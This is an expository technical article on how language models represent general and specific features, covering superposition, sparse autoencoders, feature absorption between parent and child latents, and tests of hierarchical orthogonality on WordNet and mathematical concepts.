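# Separating parent and child features in the hierarchical representations of neural networks

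## Features as directions, superposition and sparse autoencoders

In research on the inner workings of neural networks, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a text being in French, being about an animal or reporting a tennis match. Some features are special cases of others. For example, every text about a dog is also about an animal. If a network represents both properties, they share the same space and overlap. Anyone who wants to monitor or edit what a language model represents has to tell the general feature (the parent) from the special one (the child). This is hard, and the difficulty starts with how networks store features and with the sparse autoencoder, the main tool for finding them.

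### Activation vectors and feature directions

A language model processes text in layers. For each token (a word or a piece of one), every layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called the activation vector. This vector can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. The individual entries, or neurons, often have no single clear meaning. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

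The linear representation hypothesis places the meaning in directions instead. On this hypothesis the activation vector x is a weighted sum:

x = Σ zᵢaᵢ = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …

Each aᵢ is the direction of one feature, and zᵢ is the strength of that feature in the input, where zero means the feature is absent. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". The headline is about tennis, names two players, describes an event in England and reports a decisive victory, so zᵢ is above zero for each of those features. For the enormous number of other things a text could be about, zᵢ is zero, and this sparsity is important below.

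The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. Cosine similarity compares their directions by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. The result depends only on the angle between them, and is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Take two directions of length 1 in a plane, a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, and since both have length 1, this is also their cosine similarity, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. An input with z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1 has the activation vector x = 2a₁ + a₂ = (2.6, 0.8). Estimating z₁ by the dot product of x with a₁ gives 2.6 instead of 2, and estimating z₂ by the dot product of x with a₂ gives 2.2 instead of 1. This error is called interference, and it occurs because each feature contributes to the estimate of the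 other in proportion to the dot product of their directions.

Researchers disagree about how much of a network fits this description. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature has a linear direction, from a weak version, that some do. The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, which no single direction can capture. These counterexamples don't refute the weak version, but Lee and colleagues object that it is so loose that hardly anything could. They argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. The weak version is enough for studying pairs such as "dog" and "animal", provided that both features have directions in the model being studied.

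### More features than dimensions

A space of n dimensions has room for at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a network uses these extra directions to store more features than it has dimensions. Because the directions overlap slightly, the features interfere with one another, but the interference stays low as long as few features are active at once.

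The idea has precedents in neuroscience and signal processing, but its current form comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). They built a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input is a list z of artificial features, each zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into a shorter vector x = Wz, so the columns of W are the feature directions. The network then approximates the original list as ReLU(Wᵀx + b), where b is a list of adjustable offsets and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

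The trained network had two dimensions in which to represent five features. When the features were almost always active, it represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

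The ReLU makes it useful for features to share dimensions. Suppose two features share one dimension, with directions +1 and −1, so that x = z₁ − z₂, and each is either present (1) or absent (0), with probability p of being present. Reading z₁ as ReLU(x) and z₂ as ReLU(−x) is then correct except when both features are present, because they cancel and x is zero. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the total expected squared error is 2p², compared with p for a network that stores one feature perfectly and always guesses "absent" for the other. At p = 0.05, these errors are 0.005 and 0.05. Without the ReLU, the best linear readout recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

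Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear which of these results carry over to real networks. The theory has since become more exact. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims that earlier writers had tended to run together. The first is that the activation vector is a weighted sum of directions, and the second is that a dot product with some fixed vector can read each feature back. The second claim requires more dimensions. If at most k of M features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(M/k) is enough when any decoding procedure is allowed, whereas reading by dot products requires a number that grows nearly as fast as k². Both numbers grow only logarithmically with M, so exponentially many features still fit, but they grow much faster with k.

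*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a phase transition in toy models. In narrow models, some features have vectors of almost zero length, even when all features are statistically alike. Wider models represent more features, until every feature has a vector of appreciable length.

For real language models the evidence is less direct, because nobody has a true list of features to check against. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues used probes to show that compound words are spread over several neurons, which they interpreted as superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that even these experiments did not test whether the recoverable features outnumber the neurons. Still, superposition is the best-developed account of how a layer could hold so many concepts, and most work on finding features assumes it.

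### Linear probes

The simplest test for a feature that someone can name and label is a linear probe. The researcher collects activation vectors x for inputs with and without the feature, then fits a vector b so that the dot product b·x, plus an offset, predicts the label. If the probe also predicts the label on new inputs, the feature is linearly readable at that layer.

Whether probes find a linear representation can depend on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues describe a language model, studied by Nanda and colleagues, that was trained on move records from the board game Othello. The model represented the board linearly, from the point of view of the player to move. Probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% accuracy in a middle layer, while probes for black against white stones reached only 62–75%. On its own, the lower accuracy would have looked like evidence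 against a linear representation.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the feature. Shi and colleagues note that networks with random weights already make broad families of properties linearly readable, so evidence of use requires an intervention, such as removing the direction and checking whether the output changes. Probes also find only the features that researchers choose to look for.

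### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train, without labels, on the original network's activation vectors. It learns to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Researchers assume that if the original network composed its activations this way, these directions will be its features. The autoencoder's units are called latents, and a latent may or may not match a feature.

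The computation begins with the encoder. Each latent i has an encoder direction eᵢ, and its pre-activation is the dot product of eᵢ with the activation vector (after subtraction of a fixed offset), plus a bias of its own. A nonlinearity, in the basic design a ReLU, then sets negative values to zero. What remains is the latent's activation, fᵢ. In the decoder, each latent has a second vector, its decoder direction dᵢ, normally of length 1, and the reconstruction is the sum

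x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + offset

which has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all these vectors to make the squared distance between x and x̂, the reconstruction loss, as small as possible on average.

Reconstruction alone would not single out meaningful directions, because with more latents than dimensions there are endless ways to write the same vector as a sum. Training must therefore also discourage sums with many terms. Bricken and colleagues used the original method, an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of all latent activations to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty also makes every activation too small, an error called shrinkage. For example, if a single latent is active and its activation f should be 2, training minimises (2 − f)² + λf, which has its minimum at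 f = 2 − λ/2.

TopK sparsity avoids this by dropping the penalty, so the loss is only the reconstruction error. For each input, the autoencoder keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses TopK to avoid the same problem. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which introduced TopK autoencoders for language models, compared activation functions at an L0 (the average number of latents active per input) of 128. At the same reconstruction error, TopK harmed the language model's predictions less than the alternatives did. Two later variants let the number of active latents vary between inputs. BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

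A small autoencoder on the plane from the earlier example can be worked through by hand. It has three latents with decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (−1, 0), encoder directions e₁ = (1, −0.75), e₂ = (0, 1.25) and e₃ = (−1, 0), and no biases. For x = (2.6, 0.8) the pre-activations are 2, 1 and −2.6. The ReLU sets the last to zero, and the decoder returns 2d₁ + 1d₂ = (2.6, 0.8), a perfect reconstruction with two active latents. TopK with k = 1 would keep only the first latent. The reconstruction would then be (2, 0), with a squared error of 1, and would omit the second feature even though it is present in the input.

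Real autoencoders are far larger. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and examined one with 4,096 latents in detail. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses k = 64 for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, two small open language models. More powerful algorithms for finding sparse sums exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might extract features that the language model itself cannot access. An encoder made of one matrix followed by a ReLU is close to what a layer of the model can compute.

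### Why encoder and decoder directions differ

The 2022 toy model used one matrix both to write features into the vector and to read them out. A sparse autoencoder uses two, and in the example above they differ. The decoder direction d₁ = (1, 0) is what the first feature adds to the activation vector. The encoder direction e₁ = (1, −0.75) must respond to the first feature but not the second, so it has to be at right angles to d₂. This tilts it away from d₁, to a cosine similarity of 0.8. Because of that tilt, the pre-activations were exactly 2 and 1, whereas the naive readings were 2.6 and 2.2.

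Garg and colleagues use the features "cat" and "happy" to illustrate that reading a feature accurately requires its reading vector to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. The angles between the feature directions themselves are much less constrained. In an extreme case they construct, all feature directions point almost the same way and each is nearly perpendicular to its own reading vector, yet a dot product still recovers every feature. Such arrangements need long vectors. If all vectors have length 1, each feature's direction and reading vector coincide as the error goes to zero. The usual sparse autoencoder restricts the length of only its decoder directions, so its encoder vectors can point in different directions from the decoder's.

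Two latents can thus appear similar when their decoder directions are compared and opposed when their encoder directions are compared. In the example, the cosine similarity is 0.6 between the decoder directions and −0.6 between the encoder directions. The decoder shows what a latent contributes to the reconstruction and the encoder shows when it becomes active, so a latent can have a fault in one that does not appear in the other.

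### When one feature implies another

Most of this theory concerns features that occur independently. Elhage and colleagues also tested correlated features. Their toy network placed features that occur together at right angles if there was room, and side by side if there was not. With even less room, it merged two such features into one direction, their average. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a similar network on the words of Wikipedia articles and found that overlap between related words can help. "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together, so when the direction for one word adds to the reading for the other, the other word is usually present too.

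"Dog" and "animal" are a harder case because a text about a dog is always about an animal, but not the reverse. Peng and colleagues prove that if activations are sparse sums of features, the decomposition is essentially unique: any smaller dictionary that describes every activation exactly must, on some inputs, use at least twice as many directions. But the proof assumes that features occur in every combination, and "dog" never occurs without "animal". Since a text about a dog always adds both directions to the activation vector, a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct that part of the vector with two latents, one for each feature, or with a single latent whose decoder direction is the sum of both. Its training rewards using fewer latents, so the question is under what conditions it still learns to separate the two features.

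## What makes two features parent and child, and what it means to separate them

Researchers define hierarchy between features by when the features are active, not by their meaning or geometry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) defines feature f₁ as the parent of f₂ if f₂ implies f₁, meaning that f₁ is active whenever f₂ is. *Broken Latents*, a study of small artificial examples, uses the same definition and notes that a parent can have several children. The relation also holds across levels, so if "golden retriever" implies "dog" and "dog" implies "animal", then "golden retriever" implies "animal".

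The definition concerns what a network represents, which can differ from the facts. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) assumes that an activation vector that encodes "corgi" must also encode "dog". All corgis are dogs, but an early layer might encode the word "corgi" without yet encoding that it refers to a dog, in which case the implication would fail in that layer.

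### Testing for implication

In practice, researchers can apply the definition only to latents. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) does this with a test called activation coverage, which requires the supposed parent latent to be active on more than a chosen share of the inputs that activate the supposed child latent.

Many unrelated pairs pass this test. Cao and colleagues describe a latent that was active on 20% of their test tokens and had no recognisable meaning, yet counted as a parent of most of the rarer latents. Another latent responded to time expressions such as "today" and "morning". One of its supposed children responded to political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", on which the time latent was only weakly active. Cao and colleagues therefore also require that the direction of a linear probe for the child have a high cosine similarity with the decoder directions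 of both latents. The political latent scores clearly lower on this measure than two other children of the time latent, which respond to particular kinds of time expressions.

Activation coverage can also miss real parent-child pairs. If an autoencoder learns to keep the parent latent inactive whenever the child latent is active, coverage is zero, even though the child feature never occurs without the parent feature.

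### Relations that resemble hierarchy

One feature can imply another even when their correlation is weak, and two features can be strongly correlated when neither implies the other. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are about animals, and 20 of those 100 are about dogs. "Dog" implies "animal", but the correlation between the two features is only 0.43. If two other features each occur in 100 of the texts and occur together in 90, their correlation is 0.89, but neither implies the other.

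Whether two features are parent and child is also separate from whether their directions are similar. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activation vectors in which correlation, hierarchy and the overlap between directions can be set independently. It creates a hierarchy by setting a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is inactive. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of those features belong to hierarchies. The directions are chosen at random and then adjusted to reduce their overlap, so a parent and its child are no more similar in direction than two unrelated features. In the network that Prieto and colleagues trained, the words "December" and "Christmas" had overlapping directions, but neither is the other's parent, because a text can contain either word without the other.

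Hierarchy connects properties of the input, so a part-whole relation between things is not itself a hierarchy. Lee and colleagues list country to capital as a part-whole relation for which earlier work found a linear direction. Paris is part of France but not a kind of France, and a text about France need not mention Paris. The relation becomes a hierarchy only when it is restated in terms of properties, such as "mentions a place in Paris", which implies "mentions a place in France". Peng and colleagues use geography this way as one of their three test hierarchies, alongside species and word prefixes.

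Two features can overlap without either implying the other. Peng and colleagues illustrate their theory with "pet" as the parent of "dog" and "cat", but "dog" implies "pet" only in data without stray dogs. An autoencoder can also make independent features look related. *Broken Latents* describes a test with four independent features, each active on 20% of inputs, and an autoencoder with eight latents. One of the spare latents represented two of the features together, although they coincided only by chance. So a latent whose decoder direction combines two features is not evidence that one implies the other.

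### Three hard cases

The definition allows a feature to have several parents, since a feature can imply any number of others. A feature for the word "short", for example, has two candidate parents, because the word starts with S and is usually an adjective. Many models of hierarchy allow each child only one parent, including *SynthSAEBench* and *Tree SAE*, which both arrange features in trees. Representing language seems to require more than one. Chanin and colleagues cite an experiment by Bussmann and colleagues that broke a single "Einstein" latent down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E", none of which implies either of the others.

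However, "short" is a noun in "an electrical short", so the child occurs without its adjective parent, and under the strict definition the two are not parent and child. A threshold such as the one in activation coverage makes the definition a matter of degree. This is reasonable if near-implication affects an autoencoder in much the same way as strict implication, as the experiments below suggest it does.

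The opposite case is a parent that never occurs without one of its children. Every token that starts with L starts with either a capital or a lowercase L, and Chanin and colleagues found a latent for each in one autoencoder. "Starts with L" is still the parent of both, but it may be impossible to detect as a separate feature from the data. If all features have strength 1, tokens with a capital L contribute a_p + a_c₁ and tokens with a lowercase l contribute a_p + a_c₂, where a_p is the parent's direction and a_c₁ and a_c₂ are the children's. Two decoder directions reconstruct both sums perfectly, so the data provide no evidence of a third.

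This changes if the strengths of parent and child vary separately. The vectors for capital L then spread over part of the plane that contains a_p and a_c₁, and those for small l over part of the plane that contains a_p and a_c₂. The two planes meet in a line along the parent's direction. Peng and colleagues use this idea in their proof about hierarchies, in which every parent occurs with exactly one of two children. Both children are necessary, because with only one, the parent and child would always occur together, and there would be no second plane with which to identify the parent's direction.

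### Why the data do not fix the child's direction

The child's direction is harder to pin down than the parent's. Suppose that the parent and child are both active with strength 1, so that together they contribute a_p + a_c. For any number δ,

a_p + a_c = (1 − δ)a_p + (a_c + δa_p)

The right-hand side moves δ units of the parent's direction from the parent's term into the child's. Inputs that contain only the parent contribute a_p either way, and under strict implication the child never occurs alone. A dictionary containing a_p and a_c + δa_p therefore fits the data exactly as well as one containing a_p and a_c.

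Chanin and colleagues show that, for orthogonal feature directions of length 1, an ordinary autoencoder can implement this for any δ from 0 to 1. The parent latent has the encoder direction a_p − δa_c, and the child latent has a_c. When only the parent feature is present, the parent latent's activation is 1 and the child latent's is 0. When both features are present, the activations are 1 − δ and 1, as the identity requires.

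The cosine similarity between a_c + δa_p and the parent's direction is δ/√(1 + δ²):

| δ | Child's direction in the dictionary | Cosine similarity with the parent | Parent's activation when both are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | a_c − a_p | −0.71 | 2 |
| 0 | a_c | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | a_c + 0.5a_p | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 1 | a_c + a_p | 0.71 | 0 |

As δ goes from 0 to 1, the angle between parent and child shrinks from 90 to 45 degrees without any change in the data. At δ = 1, the parent latent does not activate when the child is present, which is called absorption. Training for sparsity favours absorption because it leaves one fewer latent active. With two parents, the child's direction can include part of each parent's direction. If all three directions start at right angles and the child's direction then includes both parents' directions fully, its cosine similarity with each parent is 0.58.

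Removing the component along a_p from a_c + δa_p leaves the same vector, the child-specific part, for every δ. So once the parent's direction is known, the data determine what distinguishes a dog from other animals, but not how much of "animal" belongs to the direction called "dog".

### What narrows the choice

With features of varying strength, the identity becomes

z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p − δz_c)a_p + z_c(a_c + δa_p)

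where z_p and z_c are the strengths of parent and child. If activations could be negative, every δ would work. But latents cannot have negative activations, so z_p − δz_c must be at least zero on every input, and δ can be no larger than the smallest ratio of z_p to z_c in the data. For instance, if the parent always has strength 1 and the child's strength ranges up to 2, δ can be at most 0.5 and the cosine similarity at most 0.45. The limit is looser when the two strengths rise and fall together. *SynthSAEBench* includes this option, on the reasoning that a stronger "dog" should go with a stronger "golden retriever".

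These limits apply to exact reconstruction, and training may produce a sparser solution with a small error. In one toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues varied the parent's strength around 1 and kept the child's at 1. When both were 1, the trained autoencoder's parent latent had an activation of 0.22 and its child latent 1.27. The parent latent's activation fell to 0.12 when the parent's strength was 0.90, and to zero when it was 0.75. The identity reproduces these numbers with δ at about 0.78, since 1 − 0.78 is 0.22 and the length of a_c + 0.78a_p is 1.27. At a parent strength of 0.75, the exact activation would be slightly negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero and leaves a small error. Varying the parent's strength had lowered δ from 1, but the child latent's cosine similarity with the parent was still about 0.62.

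Mixing is penalized more directly when a child occurs without its parent. To reconstruct a_c alone from a_p and a_c + δa_p, the parent latent would need an activation of −δ. Activations cannot be negative, so if δ is positive, the squared error is at least δ²/(1 + δ²), or 0.5 at δ = 1. If δ is negative, the reconstruction can be exact, but the parent latent must be active on an input without the parent. The strength of this penalty depends on how often the child occurs alone. When Chanin and colleagues let the child occur without its parent 5% of the time, mixing became weaker but did not disappear.

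Peng and colleagues reach a different range for δ because they assume more variation. In their model the child can be stronger than the parent by any factor, so the smallest ratio of z_p to z_c is effectively zero, which rules out every positive δ but allows negative ones. If we write λ for −δ, the child's direction can be a_c − λa_p for any λ of zero or more, with z_p + λz_c as the parent's new activation and z_c still the child's. The parent's new activation is above zero exactly when z_p is, so both latents are active on the same inputs as before. Their recovery theorem for hierarchies therefore guarantees that the latents are active on the right inputs, but not that they have the original directions.

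### Three senses of separable

Whether a matching activation pattern is enough depends on what "separate" means. A parent and child are separately readable if a linear probe can detect each of them, separately editable if an intervention can change one without changing the other, and separately learned if an unsupervised method such as a sparse autoencoder gives each its own latent.

Tests of readability depend heavily on the choice of inputs. In the example with 1,000 texts, a perfect probe for "animal" would also be 92% accurate as a probe for "dog", because it would be wrong only on the 80 texts about other animals. Only those 80 texts can show whether the two features are separately readable.

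Editing one feature without changing the other has to be defined more weakly for a parent and child than for other pairs. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, call two concepts causally separable if they can vary freely and in isolation. Language and gender qualify, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. "Dog" and "animal" do not, because every dog is an animal. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise requires that moving along one attribute's direction leave other attributes unchanged, but only those that are causally separable from it. Neither framework covers what should happen to "animal" when someone edits "dog". A sensible standard is that an edit can remove "dog", or replace it with "cat", without changing "animal", and can add "animal"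 without adding "dog". Removing "animal" while keeping "dog" is not a meaningful goal.

A feature can be readable from a network's activations even when the autoencoder has no single latent that activates every time the feature is present. Chanin and colleagues found a latent that activates on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word activates instead. A linear probe on the same activation vectors still detects that "short" starts with S.

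A good probe may not be a good editing tool either. Park and colleagues point out that if French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could also pick up gender. Even a probe that reads one feature exactly can change another when used for editing. Suppose the two directions in the earlier worked example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), belong to a parent and its child. The encoder direction (1, −0.75) reads the parent's strength exactly, but adding it to an activation vector lowers the child's reading by 0.94. Adding the parent's own direction leaves that reading unchanged.

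Interventions can also work when the autoencoder has not learned the features separately. *HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) studies families such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear", which can collapse into one shared direction. Adding such a direction to a language model's activations raised the model's scores for the parent category, subtracting it lowered them, and random directions had no effect. But the children's directions had comparable effects, so the experiment shows control over the whole family, not over the parent alone.

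Features that are learned separately may not be separately editable. Suppose an autoencoder has one latent for "animal" and one for "dog", and each is active on exactly the right inputs, so the two are perfectly separated by activation. But the dog latent has the decoder direction a_c + 0.5a_p. Subtracting that direction from a_p + a_c to remove "dog" from a text about a dog leaves only 0.5a_p, so the edit also removes half of "animal". If the dog latent's direction were instead a_c − a_p (δ = −1), the same edit would leave 2a_p, doubling "animal".

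## The angle between parent and child concepts in language models

The data alone do not determine how much of "animal" belongs to the direction for "dog", but researchers can measure this in a trained language model. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known prediction, that the vector for "dog" is the vector for "animal" plus a second vector at right angles to it, which distinguishes dogs from other animals. Under this claim, called hierarchical orthogonality, "animal" is at right angles to "dog minus animal" but not to "dog" itself.

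For example, if the vector for "animal" is (3, 0) and the difference is (0, 4), the vector for "dog" is (3, 4). Their cosine similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. Whenever hierarchical orthogonality holds, the cosine similarity equals the parent's length divided by the child's, so the child's vector must be longer.

In the notation used above for the child's direction, δ = 1 gives the whole vector for "dog" and δ = 0 gives the difference. Park and colleagues point out that the whole vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" overlap strongly, so they may be hard for sparse autoencoders to disentangle, while "animal", "mammal minus animal" and "bird minus animal" would be cleanly separated and just as easy to interpret.

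### Why a right angle

The argument is about the last step of a language model, where it computes the probability of each possible next token. By then the network has turned the text so far into a context vector λ, and each token y in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector γ(y). The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). Adding a vector v to the context vector therefore changes the log-odds of token y₁ against token y₀ by v·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)), regardless of the text.

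Under Park and colleagues' definition, adding a vector for "animal" should raise the odds of animal words against all other words without changing the odds of "sparrow" against "trout". If it changed those odds, it would represent a mixture of "animal" and "bird". Likewise, changing bird to fish should not change whether the text is about an animal. The group's earlier framework required independence only from concepts that vary freely, such as language and gender. The new definition also requires independence from concepts further down the hierarchy.

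The vector for "animal" therefore has the same dot product with every animal word, and a single lower dot product with all other words. A suitable choice of origin makes the lower value zero. The vector can then be scaled so that every animal word projects exactly onto its tip, which gives the concept a length as well as a direction.

A vector that has the same dot product with all animal words is perpendicular to the difference between any two of them, and so to the difference between any two averages of animal words. If each concept's vector is the average of its words, "dog minus animal" is a difference between two such averages, so the vector is perpendicular to it.

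The proof by Park and colleagues does not assume averages, but it needs a change of coordinates. Context vectors and token vectors belong to different spaces, and angles between concepts mean little until a linear transformation makes the two spaces comparable. Park and colleagues estimate this transformation by whitening, which subtracts the mean of all token vectors and rescales the space so that the tokens vary equally in every direction. This changes the angles but not the model's predictions, because the context vectors undergo the inverse transformation.

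The theorem also implies that "animal" is at right angles to "bird minus fish", and that "animal minus plant" is at right angles to "bird minus mammal". Along a chain such as organism, animal, dog, each step is at right angles to the one before, so the squared lengths of the steps add up as in Pythagoras' theorem. These results hold only if the vectors exist. Gemma-2B, a small open language model, has 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so in general no vector can meet the requirements exactly for all tokens. Experiments have to measure how closely the model meets them.

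### Categories as triangles and tetrahedra

Park and colleagues represent a category with several values, such as {mammal, bird, fish}, as a polytope, a shape with flat sides and sharp corners. Each corner is the vector for one value. Any list of concepts produces a polytope, even an arbitrary list such as {dog, sandwich, running}.

A more specific result follows for natural categories if the model can assign any probabilities to their values. It must then be able to make "fish" more likely without changing the odds of "mammal" against "bird". If the three vectors lay on one line, no movement along it could do this, but if they form a triangle, moving towards the "fish" corner, perpendicular to the opposite side, does. By the same reasoning, four values form a tetrahedron. Such shapes, in which k corners span k − 1 dimensions, are called simplices. By the theorem, the vector for "animal"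 is perpendicular to the whole triangle, so moving within the triangle changes only the kind of animal. The differences between k siblings thus take up k − 1 dimensions in addition to the parent's one.

### Tests on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested these predictions on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns and verbs from general to specific. For each concept, they collected the single-token words that fall under it and used linear discriminant analysis to estimate the concept's vector from the whitened unembedding vectors of those words. This method finds the direction along which the words lie far from the origin relative to their spread. Simply averaging the word vectors gave noisier estimates.

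The concept vectors generalised to new words. When a concept's vector was estimated from 70% of its words, the other 30% projected close to the expected value of 1 and random words projected close to 0. When the word vectors were randomly reassigned among words, the held-out words also projected close to 0.

Adding a vector of length 1 for the parent contrast, "animal minus plant", raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. For the child concepts, the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words changed by only −0.06 on average. But the standard deviation across word pairs was 1.22, so the odds for a typical pair shifted by a factor of about three in one direction or the other. Two other cases, fluid against solid and scientist against contestant, showed the same pattern.

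The test statistic for hierarchical orthogonality is the cosine similarity between "child minus parent" and "parent". In Gemma-2B, it was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy. The verb hierarchy and a second model, LLaMA-3-8B, gave the same result. Without whitening, the statistic in Gemma was not close to 0.

### What a right angle is evidence of

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly orthogonal. In 2,048 dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically about ±0.02. Critics raised this point against an early version of the work. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a 2024 post that repeated the analysis with other sets of words, reports that the orthogonality occurs "practically everywhere", including where no hierarchy should produce it. A follow-up, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argues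 that the orthogonality and polytope results are both trivially true in high-dimensional spaces.

In the published version of the paper, Park and colleagues controlled for this by replacing each parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the statistic moved far away from 0. This rules out the simplest form of the objection. If u and v are unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine similarity between u − v and v is −0.71, because u − v contains −v. More generally, if two vectors of equal length have a cosine similarity of ρ, the statistic is −√((1 − ρ)/2). The control therefore shows that a child overlaps with its own parent more than with a random concept, but not where the overlap comes from.

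Part of the perpendicularity comes from the word lists. Every word for a dog is also on the list for "animal", so the two estimates share data. Suppose that 100 animal words, 20 of them for dogs, have random vectors of length 1, all at right angles. The average of the animal words has a squared length of 1/100, and its dot product with the average of the dog words is also 1/100. "Dog minus animal" is then exactly perpendicular to "animal", and the cosine similarity between the two concepts is 0.45, even though the vectors contain no meaning. Park and colleagues give a general version of this calculation, and their control is consistent with it, since the statistic was still close to 0 after they shuffled the vectors among the words.

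They then reduced the overlap by drawing a separate random 70% of the words for each concept. The statistic stayed close to 0 with real vectors but fell to around −0.2 with shuffled ones. In the example with 100 words, the same procedure gives −0.14. The evidence that the right angle reflects meaning is therefore the gap between about −0.2 and about 0. The gap is real, since −0.2 is a large value in 2,048 dimensions, but it is much smaller than the comparison with random parents suggests.

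Siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" provide better evidence. Their vectors are clearly similar in the real model, but the similarity between siblings disappeared after shuffling, while the similarity between parents and children persisted. Siblings share no words, so their similarity must come from a component that the model gives to both.

### The same pair, similar or unrelated

Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested the claim in mathematics, where "is a" has an exact meaning. For example, every group is a monoid, and every monoid is a semigroup. Gangloff had a language model write up to 90 short texts about each of 201 concepts, ran the texts through open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and recorded the activation vector at the last token of each text.

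With the estimator of Park and colleagues, applied to 32 structures, the statistic was −0.67 to −0.68 for a concept and its parent, and −0.70 for a concept and a random unrelated one. Hierarchical orthogonality requires a value of 0. If the vectors have equal lengths, the measured values correspond to cosine similarities of about 0.1 between child and parent and 0.02 between unrelated concepts. By this measure, a concept such as group is only slightly more similar to its parent, monoid, than to an unrelated concept.

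The same kinds of pairs looked closely related under a different estimator, which defines a concept's vector as the average activation on its texts minus the average over all concepts. Gangloff measured how strongly a child's texts score on the parent's vector, as a ratio to the score of the parent's own texts. Hierarchical orthogonality requires a ratio of 1, but the average was 0.72–0.85 for parents and 0.52–0.59 for grandparents.

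The ratios depend heavily on which average is subtracted. When Gangloff subtracted the average of general mathematical texts instead, the ratio in the 7-billion-parameter model was 0.96 for parents but also 0.86 for unrelated structures, because all the vectors shared a large common component. The high ratio for parents therefore could not be taken as confirmation. Subtracting the average over all concepts removed the shared component, and the ratios became 0.76 for parents and −0.03 for unrelated structures.

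Whitening has a similar effect on shared components. Suppose the vectors for a parent and a child are (4, 1, 0) and (4, 0, 1), where the first coordinate represents a shared topic. Their cosine similarity is 0.94, and the orthogonality statistic is −0.17. If activations vary four times as much along the first coordinate as along the others, whitening divides it by four. The vectors become (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.5 and a statistic of −0.5. When there are no more samples than dimensions, whitening makes all samples almost exactly perpendicular to one another, however similar they were before.

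The two studies also differ in a way that probably explains much of the gap between their results. In WordNet, the child's words are among the parent's words. Gangloff's texts about groups do not also count as texts about monoids. The statistic therefore has a different default in each design:

| Data for parent and child | Value without any semantic relation | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Nested word lists | about 0 | about 0 |
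| Separate 70% samples of nested word lists | about −0.2 | about 0 |
| Separate texts for each concept, whitened | about −0.7 | −0.67 to −0.68 |

Only the middle row favours hierarchical orthogonality, and it concerns single words in the last layer. The hypothesis has no support so far for concepts expressed by whole texts.

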